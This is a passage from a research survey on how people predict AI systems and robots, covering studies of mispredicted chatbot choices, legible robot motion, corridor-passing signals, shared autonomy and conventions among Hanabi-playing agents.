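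*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) measured how well people predict machines, which the evidence above does not show. In the study, 300 Americans made nine economic decisions for real money, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The table gives the averages for four of the decisions.

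| Decision | People's own choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Number from 0 to 100, where the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. People expected GPT-4o to cooperate about as often as they did, but it hardly ever cooperated. However, it gave away more than they expected, so they were not simply too optimistic about it. In all nine problems, the average prediction was about four to twelve times as far from the AI's choice as from the average human choice.

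In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted the choices of human participants much more accurately, expecting 56% to cooperate when 55% did. People therefore seem to have a good model of human choices, which they also apply to AI. The size of the error may be specific to GPT-4o, which had to answer without reasoning first. He and colleagues accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect.

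### Where the human template fails

In the crossing example, which used invented figures for human drivers, early slowing raised the pedestrian's probability that the car would yield from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driverless car slows early in 80% of the cases where it will yield, as human drivers do, but in 60% of the cases where it won't, compared with 20% for human drivers. The probability that it will yield after slowing early is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, but a pedestrian who wrongly uses the figures for human drivers still believes it is 0.8. If she steps out every time a driverless car slows early, she will be wrong in 43% of cases instead of the 20% she expects. She would need five independent cues as weak as this one to justify a probability of 0.8.

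Her figures depend on several assumptions about drivers, each of which can fail separately. One is about what the driver has seen. A driver who looks straight at a pedestrian has almost certainly seen her, but the gaze of someone sitting in a driverless car doesn't show what the software has detected. According to *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020), image classifiers often surprise their users, who seem to expect them to work like human vision.

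With language models, the equivalent problem is working out what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An observer who sees a model act on a false statement may not be able to tell whether it was mistaken or playing a role.

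People also have to guess the agent's goals, and they tend to start from their own preferences. In the experiment by He and colleagues, someone who gave away ten tokens more than average expected the AI to give away about 3.5 more than other participants expected. People project their preferences onto other people to a similar degree, but doing so harms those predictions less. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI tools predicted the AI's choices more accurately.

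People can also misread a machine's action if they assume it involves the same sacrifice of time or effort as a person's. Early slowing is good evidence of a human driver's intentions because drivers dislike losing time, but a driverless car's designers may have given little weight to a few lost seconds. Similarly, a long, carefully organised report from a colleague suggests hours of thought, but a language model can write one in seconds, so the report's length is weak evidence of how carefully the model checked the facts.

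The last assumption is that different actors are different individuals. Suppose each of ten drivers independently has a 10% chance of overlooking a pedestrian in a dark coat. They will almost never all overlook her. But if ten cars run the same software, which fails to detect her in 10% of lighting conditions, all ten will miss her on some evenings. Identical software also helps observers, who can learn about every car in the fleet by watching one, at least until the next update.

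However, copies of a language model don't necessarily behave alike. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) notes that the same model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts. So a programmer who knows how a coding agent responds to her instructions may be wrong about how it will respond to a colleague's.

### From one answer to the next

People expect abilities to go together. They assume, for example, that someone who can do calculus can also add up a bill. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people apply this reasoning to language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task.

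For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to revise it after a wrong answer than after a right one, with probabilities of 0.46 and 0.32 in a statistical model fitted to the responses. Their generalisations sometimes failed badly. For example, Meta's language model Llama-2 kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with nearly the same wording.

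Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations matched what eight language models could do:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's probability that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Dividing the total by its maximum gives a perfect match a score of 1. An α of 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure it is right. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at α = 1 (0.569) and the worst at α = 99 (0.379).

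Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give cautious users false confidence. The evidence is rather thin, since the best score at α = 99 was only 0.392 and the beliefs came from the statistical model instead of from people who had used each system. But the reasoning holds regardless of these results. If a model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus, users may trust it with all three and end up with more errors than if it could only do arithmetic.

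Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found more specifically that people tend to assume tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers still expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder. Difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it affected other participants' predictions of a human's answers. Accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers would have shown no such effect. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

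Dreyfuss and Raux found the same effect outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed parents real mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some saw mistakes a sensible person might make, while others saw baffling ones. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is baffling. Among parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the baffling mistakes. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the baffling mistakes made it look worse than it was.

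GPT-4, Llama-2 and ChatGPT 3.5 have all had successors, whose strengths may be more or less like those of humans. People's habits in judging AI look more persistent. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how people both overestimate and underestimate AI, and argues that repeated use can't fully correct either error. It cites a 2015 experiment in which people avoided an algorithm's forecasts after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

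Past performance also changes how people respond to a machine's next move. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% of the time for the rest. People failed to correct 11% of the poor robot's mistakes but 3% of the good one's. They also interrupted 10% of the good robot's correct movements, compared with 2% of the poor one's.

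Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people demanded more of the good robot and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue from correcting the poor robot probably doesn't explain the result, because participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

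### Agents that state their intentions

An agent could spare people some of this guesswork by announcing what it is about to do. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) tested this in *Trusting Artificial Agents* using Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and prepare as many dishes as they can. Sixty people each played 50 short games with a simple software partner, and half of them could see which recipe and actions the partner was planning.

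People who saw the partner's plans trusted the partner more (p = 0.028; if seeing the plans had no effect, about 3% of such studies would show a difference at least this large). They also pressed fewer keys, which suggests less wasted movement. But the teams' scores did not differ detectably (p = 0.370).

*Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* (Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, 2023) reports two further experiments. In one, 68 players could also hand ingredients to their AI partner. Players who saw the partner's plans handed over ingredients more often and again trusted it more, but their teams scored significantly worse. In the other, with 100 players, seeing the plans made people feel more responsible for the result when the team couldn't succeed without them.

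Scores were probably lower because the partner was a poor cook, as Berberian and colleagues acknowledge. Helping it was friendly but a bad way to score points. The partner announced what it would do next, but players couldn't tell from this whether they would be better off doing the job themselves. The same announcements might well have raised scores with a more capable partner, but these experiments can't show that. They do show that people's trust in an agent can grow while the team's results get worse.

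### What people expect of an AI in a given role

People apply some social norms to machines without being told to. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Clifford Nass and others had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave higher ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different computer or a paper questionnaire did. They were apparently being polite to the computer, although this doesn't show that they thought it had feelings.

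Among humans, behavioural norms depend on the relationship. A colleague who needs a meeting room can reasonably ask someone to finish early, but the same request from a stranger would seem odd. In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) ask whether people expect an AI system in the role of colleague or friend to follow the norms of that role, and whether people might come to expect humans to behave more like AI. The paper proposes how to study these questions but reports no results, so designers who call an agent a "colleague" don't yet know which expectations come with the title.

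### A useful default or a source of error?

Those who defend reading machines in human terms point out that it often works. *Can AI systems have free will?* goes further and argues that, if Dennett's criterion is right, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is good evidence that they are agents. *AI and World Models* (2026), by contrast, says that people instinctively but wrongly assume language models have beliefs, desires, feelings and even consciousness, and that this has caused a major problem in the use of AI.

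This objection is mainly about what language models are, and it could be correct even if the intentional stance predicted their behaviour perfectly. The prediction experiments are stronger evidence against the stance as a useful default. People consistently expected GPT-4o's choices to be closer to their own than they were, and ordinary experience with AI didn't seem to help. Still, people need some initial way to predict an unfamiliar machine, and asking what it is trying to achieve is usually more practical than asking how its code works. It is unclear whether they will give up expectations based on humans once they have better ones.

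In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, more participants learned where an AI was strong when it seemed less human. Participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, each for a single mathematics problem, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, and 55% correctly chose it only for the hard problems. When it was presented as a "black box", those figures were 15% and 73%. In both cases, most participants learned where the AI was strong when they got clear feedback.

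Without such feedback, even progress in AI can leave people worse off. He and colleagues show this with a model in which a user can delegate a decision to an AI, study the problem at a cost, or make a default choice. The loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default choice loses 1 on average, the AI is always off by 2.1, and the user thinks the AI's error is half its actual size. The user expects to lose 1.05², or about 1.10, by delegating, and so doesn't delegate. With a better AI that is off by only 1.9, the user expects to lose about 0.90, and so delegates whenever studying the problem would cost more than that, but actually loses 3.61.

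## How can an agent's movements and choices show what it is about to do?

People misjudge machines partly because they rely on expectations that fit other people. Engineers can do little to change those expectations, but they can design an agent's behaviour so that the same expectations help people predict correctly what it will do. For example, a robot arm reaching for one of two cups can move in a way that shows early which cup it will take, without a screen or voice to announce it.

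*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's movement toward a goal. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the movement. Predictability is how well the movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The paper's experiments supported its model's prediction that the two can conflict.

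### Why the most expected movement can be hard to read

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating Human Observer Inferences into Robot Motion Planning*, trace the two properties to inferences that run in opposite directions, from a known goal to the movement and from the movement to an unknown goal:

Predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal)

Legible motion maximises P(goal | motion)

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given a movement depends on how likely that movement is under every possible goal. A predictable movement therefore only has to be likely under the agent's true goal, while a legible one also has to be unlikely under the others.

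Suppose the arm's cheapest path to either cup costs 10, where cost is roughly distance, and the observer starts out thinking that both cups are equally likely. In the 2013 model, as Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I’m doing*, restate it, the observer gives each cup this weight:

weight = exp(−(cost so far + cheapest remaining cost − cheapest cost from the start))

The expression inside the outer brackets is the size of the detour, the amount by which the arm's total cost will exceed the minimum if it ends up at that cup. Suppose the arm can start in two ways, with invented costs. An almost straight start costs 4 and leaves 6.2 to the true cup and 6.4 to the other. A start that curves out to the side of the true cup costs 4.5 and leaves 6.0 to the true cup and 7.5 to the other.

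| Start | Detour if heading for the true cup | Detour if heading for the other cup | Weight of the true cup | Weight of the other cup | Belief in the true cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curved | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

The curve is less predictable, since its weight under the true cup is lower, but it is much more legible because it would be a very odd way to reach the other cup. The observer's belief rises from 0.55 to 0.82, and the arm travels 10.5 in total instead of 10.2.

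If the cups stood at opposite ends of the table, the arm would have no reason to curve. An observer would not mistake a direct path to one cup for a path to the other, so the most predictable movement would also be the most legible. Predictability and legibility conflict when efficient paths to different goals begin in nearly the same way.

### Early evidence, and too much of it

Any movement that ends at the true cup makes the goal obvious eventually. To reward movements that make it obvious soon, Dragan and colleagues score legibility as an average of the observer's belief over time, with more weight on the early part. For a movement that lasts T seconds, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, give the weight at time t as T − t:

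legibility = sum of (T − t) × P(true goal | motion up to t) / sum of (T − t)

The original uses an integral, which is in effect a sum over very many moments. With three moments in a four-second movement, the beliefs after one, two and three seconds get weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the straight movement produces beliefs of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95, it scores 0.67. If the curved one produces 0.82, 0.92 and 0.99, it scores 0.88.

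An arm that maximised this score alone would exaggerate its movement. Suppose it swings so wide that the first part of its path is 7.5 long and ends 7 from the true cup and 10.5 from the other. The formula then gives a belief of 0.97 in the true cup, although the arm's full path is 14.5 long and the cup was only 10 away at the start. A real observer would probably think something was wrong with the arm.

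The formula leaves this out because its list of goals contains only the two cups. Suppose the observer also assigns a 5% prior probability to the arm being faulty, and that a fault gives any movement a weight of 0.5. She then thinks a fault is 7% likely after the modest curve and 82% likely after the wide swing. Her belief in the true cup after the wide swing is only 17%.

The planner in Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), *Generating Legible Motion*, searches only within a "trust region", which limits how far the movement may stray from what the observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa tested the movements on people with no experience of robots. Legibility rose significantly within the region, but movements outside it confused people and made them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

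Within such limits, legible movement seems to help people who work with a robot. According to Faria and colleagues, people who filled orders with a robot in a mock coffee shop found it easier to work with when its movements were legible than when they were merely efficient. Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that legible and predictable movement improved people's trust and comfort, as well as performance in a physical task shared with a robot.

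### From movements to decisions

An agent can also reveal its goal by the order in which it does things. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) gives the example of two partners assembling a cabinet with drawers. If one collects all the frame pieces before joining any of them, the other can see that the frame comes first and work on the drawers. The other would learn much less if the first partner fetched each piece only when it was needed.

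Faria and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a planning method. The agent first works out how useful each available action would be for each possible goal. Its reward at each step is the probability an observer would give to its true goal after seeing that action in that situation, and it plans ahead to maximise this reward over time. In a game with several apples, an agent going for the gold one takes a route that stays far from the others.

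This method treats each step separately and ignores what the observer has already seen. An older method tracked the observer's belief through the whole task, which is closer to how people watch, but it required far more computation. In most of the tests by Faria and colleagues, the older method failed to find a plan within two hours about half the time, while the simpler method always found one.

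In an online study, 150 people watched short videos of a robot crossing a maze towards one of six coloured areas and stopped each video when they thought they knew the destination. They were right 85% of the time with the legible robot and 70% with one that took the most efficient route. Their average time was also shorter with the legible robot, at 15.7 seconds instead of 18.2, but a wrong answer counted as the full length of the video, so some of that gain may reflect the better accuracy.

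The 2025 paper uses only simulated agents to test whether teams finish sooner when their leader acts legibly. In the first game, two agents had to collect six food items in a set order, and both were needed to collect each item. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer the next item from the leader's moves. Each type of leader played 250 games on each of seven grids.

Followers generally identified the next item sooner with a legible leader, by up to about one step on the smaller grids and by 8 to 17 steps on the largest three. On the smallest grid, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.08). Teams with a legible leader also finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grids. On those five, the leader's detours saved more time than they took, because the follower spent less time walking towards the wrong food.

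In the second game, two hunters chased seven prey that ran away. On the smallest grid, the legible team caught all seven in about 90 steps, while the efficient team took 113. On the two larger grids, the teams took equally long. Faria and colleagues suspect that a leader who took time to signal gave the prey more time to cluster.

These followers inferred goals by Bayes' rule, much as the legible leader's planning method assumes. People may not infer goals this way, so the gains probably show what legible leadership can achieve when the leader has a good model of its partner.

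Often the observer already knows the agent's goal and wants to know how the agent will reach it. In explicable planning, the agent follows the plan the observer expects, even if another plan would be more efficient. Suppose an office robot delivers post to rooms 1 to 6, and the quickest order is 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 because of how the lifts run. Staff who see it pass room 2 on its way to room 6 may think it has skipped a delivery. If it visits the rooms in numerical order, the round takes a few minutes longer, but everyone can tell when their post will arrive.

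Explicable planning is similar to predictability, but it puts more emphasis on what the observer believes about the robot and the building, which may be wrong. If staff expect the robot to use a corridor that they don't know is closed, it has to either surprise them with another plan or tell them about the closure. An explicable plan can also reveal little about the robot's goal. If a robot always starts at room 1, starting there today doesn't show that it has an urgent parcel for room 5.

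### Which intention should a robot show?

In the cup example, the agent needs to reveal its goal. Two people who meet in a corridor instead need to know on which side they will pass. Either side works if they choose compatibly, so this is a coordination problem, and knowing each other's destination doesn't solve it.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested which intention a robot should show there. They built a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in a laboratory. Each of 45 people walked back and forth along it, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot kept coming the other way. In each trial of about 80 seconds, the robot used one of five strategies:

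- With no signalling, it only tried to reach the far end efficiently and avoid the person.
- With destination signalling, it also favoured movements that made its end of the corridor clear.
- With a fixed side, it steered early towards the left or right, which the experimenters had picked at random.
- With an adaptive side, it predicted which side the person would take and showed early that it was taking the other.
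- With Social Momentum, an older method, it reinforced whichever side the two were already starting to take. The method treats them as two bodies turning around each other, and the direction of the turn gives the side.

After each trial, people rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. Goyal and colleagues later calculated two more measures from the recorded movements. One is how many seconds before their closest approach the person and robot were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance. The other is the robot's share of the collision avoidance.

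| Strategy | Competence | Discomfort | Seconds in advance | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
| No signalling | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |

People rated both adaptive strategies as significantly more competent than the other three. Destination signalling came last, although the gap between 4.62 and 5.05 could be due to chance. Destination signalling also made people change speed more abruptly than any strategy that signalled a side, and some complained that the robot ignored where they were.

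The formulas show why signalling the destination achieved so little. The corridor has only two ends, so the robot's direction of travel already shows which one it is heading for. The most legible path was therefore the direct one, which people already expected. Rewarding the robot for keeping to that path made it less likely to move aside.

Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly and accurately tell "where the robot wants to go", and the answers did not differ significantly between strategies. This counts against the idea that people understood the better strategies more clearly. The wording may explain the result, because participants could take it to mean the robot's destination, which was obvious in every trial. But this was the only direct question about legibility. The evidence that people recognised the passing side sooner comes from how they walked, and Goyal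 and colleagues chose the most relevant measures after seeing no difference in the answers.

The researchers also checked whether the better strategies had simply followed local habit. People had a usual side, and 69% of all encounters ended on it. The share was highest with destination signalling (81%) and no signalling (76%), where the person in effect chose the side. It was only 51% with the fixed side, but those encounters resolved about a second earlier. So a clear signal helped people coordinate even when it went against their convention about half the time.

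People noticed little of this benefit, since they rated the fixed-side robot no more competent than the one that didn't signal. Several people who criticized it said it failed to adapt to them. The adaptive strategies signal a side and also leave the person the side they seem to want, so the study can't separate the value of the information from the value of the extra room.

In the second study, 45 other people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Goyal and colleagues used three strategies and took their undistracted comparison group from the first study. They expected signalling to help distracted people more, but distraction did not detectably change the effect of any strategy.

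Distracted people no longer rated the strategies differently, but the robot's strategy still affected how they walked. They were on course to pass comfortably 2.35 seconds in advance with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds without signalling. They also changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than without signalling. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted walkers respond to simple movement cues without working out what the robot intends. However, the distraction was fairly mild, as 91% of participants answered every question correctly, and the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, well below walking pace.

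These results favour showing the intention that the other person's next move depends on. The formula for legibility stays the same, but the goals are "left" and "right" instead of the two ends of the corridor. For a car at a crossing, the goals would be "yield" and "go first", and its route across town would be irrelevant.

When a person and a robot share control, the person needs to know which goal the robot has inferred for them. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick, and the robot infers which object they want and helps to reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell from an efficient movement whether the robot has inferred the right one, so they keep steering.

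Liu and colleagues have the robot favour actions that set its guess apart from the most confusable alternative:

legibility of an action = log P(action | guessed goal) − log P(action | most confusable other goal)

For the two cups, this gives 0.2 for the straight start and 1.5 for the curved one. The robot can calculate this value for one action at a time, so it can respond at once when the user changes direction.

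In an on-screen test, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. The program paused halfway, and they had to say which target the robot was aiming for. They were right in 54% of trials with efficient help, hardly better than guessing, compared with 96% with legible help and 99% with twice as much weight on legibility. The stronger version seemed more intuitive but no better to work with, and some participants found it too assertive.

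### What legible behaviour costs and assumes

Liu and colleagues also measured how legibility affects completion time on a real robot arm, which 15 people steered towards one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible help reduced their joystick input by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Someone who finds a joystick tiring would probably accept the delay. In a warehouse where workers already know which box comes next, legible movement would slow the task without giving them any information they need.

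In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) let the designer choose how legible a robot's movement should be. They trained a generative model on paths ranging from ambiguous to highly legible, so it can produce a path at any requested level of legibility. They tested it only in simulation, without human observers, so we don't yet know whether people notice the intermediate levels.

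Legible help could also do harm if the robot guesses the wrong target. In the system built by Liu and colleagues, the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20% when the robot is confident and close to its guessed target, so the user would have more trouble correcting a mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it. A clear movement towards the wrong object should, however, reveal the mistake sooner.

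Viewpoint is another difficulty, because a curve that is obvious from above may be almost invisible to someone sitting in line with it. In an experiment by Faria and colleagues, a robot served water to groups of three people who didn't know the order of serving. Legible movements generally worked better than efficient ones, which sometimes led people to get in each other's way. But from some seats, a movement meant for one person looked as if it was meant for another. In a later online study, movements planned for all three viewpoints at once made the robot's target easier to predict.

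Wallkotter and colleagues tested how well legibility models match people's guesses about a robot's target. They filmed a robot arm making eight movements, each towards one of three objects, stopped each film at four points, and had 640 people guess the target. They scored the same clips with ten legibility models from six papers. The correlations between the models' scores and the share of correct guesses were mostly only around 0.5 in size, and for some models they were negative. Those models penalised long paths, so they gave lower scores to clips that showed more of the movement, even though people could guess the target more easily from those clips.

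In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements, each from one of three angles. The angle changed how often they guessed correctly, but most of the models don't account for it and so gave all three views the same score. The model by Dragan and colleagues also wrongly rated the straighter movement as more legible. Two movements are too few to reject a model, and Wallkotter and colleagues did not tune any of the ten to the task. Still, a robot that relied on one of these scores could take a longer path without being any easier to understand.

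The formulas also need an assumption about how much weight observers give to small differences in cost. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a parameter λ that divides every cost. It is the inverse of β, which the first section used for the strictness of the observer's expectations. The two-cup figures above assume a λ of 1. If the observer is less attentive and λ is 2, the curved start raises her belief to 0.68 instead of 0.82, and the straight start leaves it at about 0.52. A robot that overestimates her attention will therefore stop signalling too soon.

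A robot can avoid some of these assumptions by learning from real observers. One of the ten models that Wallkotter and colleagues compared scores a movement partly on whether people guess its goal correctly and how long they take. It matched human judgements far better than the others did, as expected for a model that uses those judgements as input. But people have to watch and guess every time it scores a new movement, which is the work a formula is mainly meant to avoid.

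## How much do conventions tell Hanabi players, and what do AI players miss?

A robot arm can show which cup it will take without any prior agreement, because reaching in a wide curve makes sense for only one cup. People who share conventions can tell each other much more, but in most settings nobody can say how much of the message comes from the convention. The card game Hanabi is an exception because its rules define exactly what each message literally means. Researchers can therefore calculate what a player would know from the literal content alone and compare that with how well the player does.

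In the two-player game, partners build five shared stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names one colour or one number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and each discard restores one. Playing a card that doesn't fit on its stack loses the team one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to 25, although under the standard rules a team that loses all its lives gets 0.

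Tokens are too scarce for players to spell out the colour and number of every card, so they use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a partner who points to a card and says "green". Literally, this means only that the card is green, but if the two players have agreed to name a card's colour only when it can be played, it also means "play this". They could have reserved number hints for the same purpose, so the extra meaning is a convention in Lewis's sense. Players can build further conventions on this one. For instance, a player who leaves such a card unplayed may be signalling that something else is more urgent.

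### Codes that only a training partner understands

Many AI agents have learned Hanabi by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing with copies of itself. Any code works in self-play as long as both copies use it. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, reported that agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

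In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found the same with one of the strongest methods of the time. Their agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partner and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. One agent named a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, while another took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. As in the headlight game in the second section, opposite codes work equally well, so each training run settles on one by chance.

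Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner one has never trained or practised with. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score the full point with their training partner. A stranger may have settled on any of the nine, so choosing among them scores 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. Strangers do best to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out.

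Other-play is a training method that leads agents to this choice. It changes the goal of self-play as follows:

Self-play maximises the score of (agent, partner)

Other-play maximises the average score of (agent, partner with its labels shuffled)

In Hanabi, other-play relabels the colours during training, so one agent's red may be the other's blue. A code such as "red means discard your first card" therefore keeps failing, and the agents drop it. Other-play raised the average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable raised it to 17.65 without other-play, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

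Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages count the cards already on the stacks when a team lost its last life, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random start of training, so playing well with similar agents did not make it a good partner for people.

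Other-play removes only codes that depend on specific labels. One of the agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours doesn't change that code, but a human partner would still have no way to guess it.

### Starting from the literal meaning

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with such codes by controlling how much an agent reads into its partner's past actions. Meta AI (2022), which developed the method, explains it with a small game. Alice sees a card that is red or blue, and Bob has to guess its colour. If he is right, each wins $5. Alice can send him the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card.

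If Bob guesses blindly, each player wins $2.50 on average. Showing the card leaves each of them $4, assuming the fee comes out of each player's winnings. With an agreed code for the numbers, they would each keep the full $5, but they would lose every time if Bob had the code backwards. Two strangers should therefore pay to show the card.

Off-belief learning trains Bob to interpret Alice's past actions as if she had chosen them at random. He then learns nothing from a number, but if she shows him a red card, he still knows it is red. Both players also assume that everyone will play well from now on, so Alice learns that showing the card is worth the dollar. This works because the method treats past and future actions differently. If Alice had learned only the best response to a random partner, she would never pay, because a partner who guesses at random gains nothing from seeing the card.

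The agent this produces is called level 1. To train level 2, researchers repeat the procedure, except that the agent now interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them. It can therefore expect hints to be useful, and if its partner passes up a move that looks good, it can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make that move. Level 3 interprets past actions as if they came from level 2, and so on. Hu and colleagues proved that a given starting assumption leads to a single way of playing, so separate training runs should produce compatible agents, apart from errors in training. Level 1 averaged 20.92 points with a copy of itself, which shows roughly how well a Hanabi team can score using only the literal meaning of hints.

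Both methods are several years old. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) describes how researchers have since rewarded agents for coping with more varied play, added human-style conventions to the moves available to agents, and built stand-ins for human partners from recorded games. Most of this work judges an agent by its score with unfamiliar partners. A low score suggests that the players' conventions were incompatible, but it doesn't measure how much information those conventions conveyed.

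### Measuring what a hint conveys beyond its words

Fukushima and colleagues measure this with the convention gap:

convention gap = average literal failure probability of the cards played − share of those cards that failed

The literal failure probability is the chance that a card won't fit on its stack, given every hint so far and all the cards the player can see. It ignores any reason the partner may have had for choosing a hint. If cards fail less often than this calculation predicts, the gap is positive.

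In their example, the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. A player knows from hints that one of their cards is red or blue and is not a 1. The deck contains two copies of each 2, 3 and 4 and one copy of each 5.

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies left | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
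| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Eight copies are left and three could be played, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. (When hints have also narrowed down the player's other cards, the calculation has to account for every possible hand.) If players made 100 plays like this one and 10 failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

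Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap settles at zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal information they produce.
- The player acts only on what the game has shown them.

A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or number meets the second condition. In about two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points. So if the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a lasting gap shows that the partner's choices conveyed extra information.

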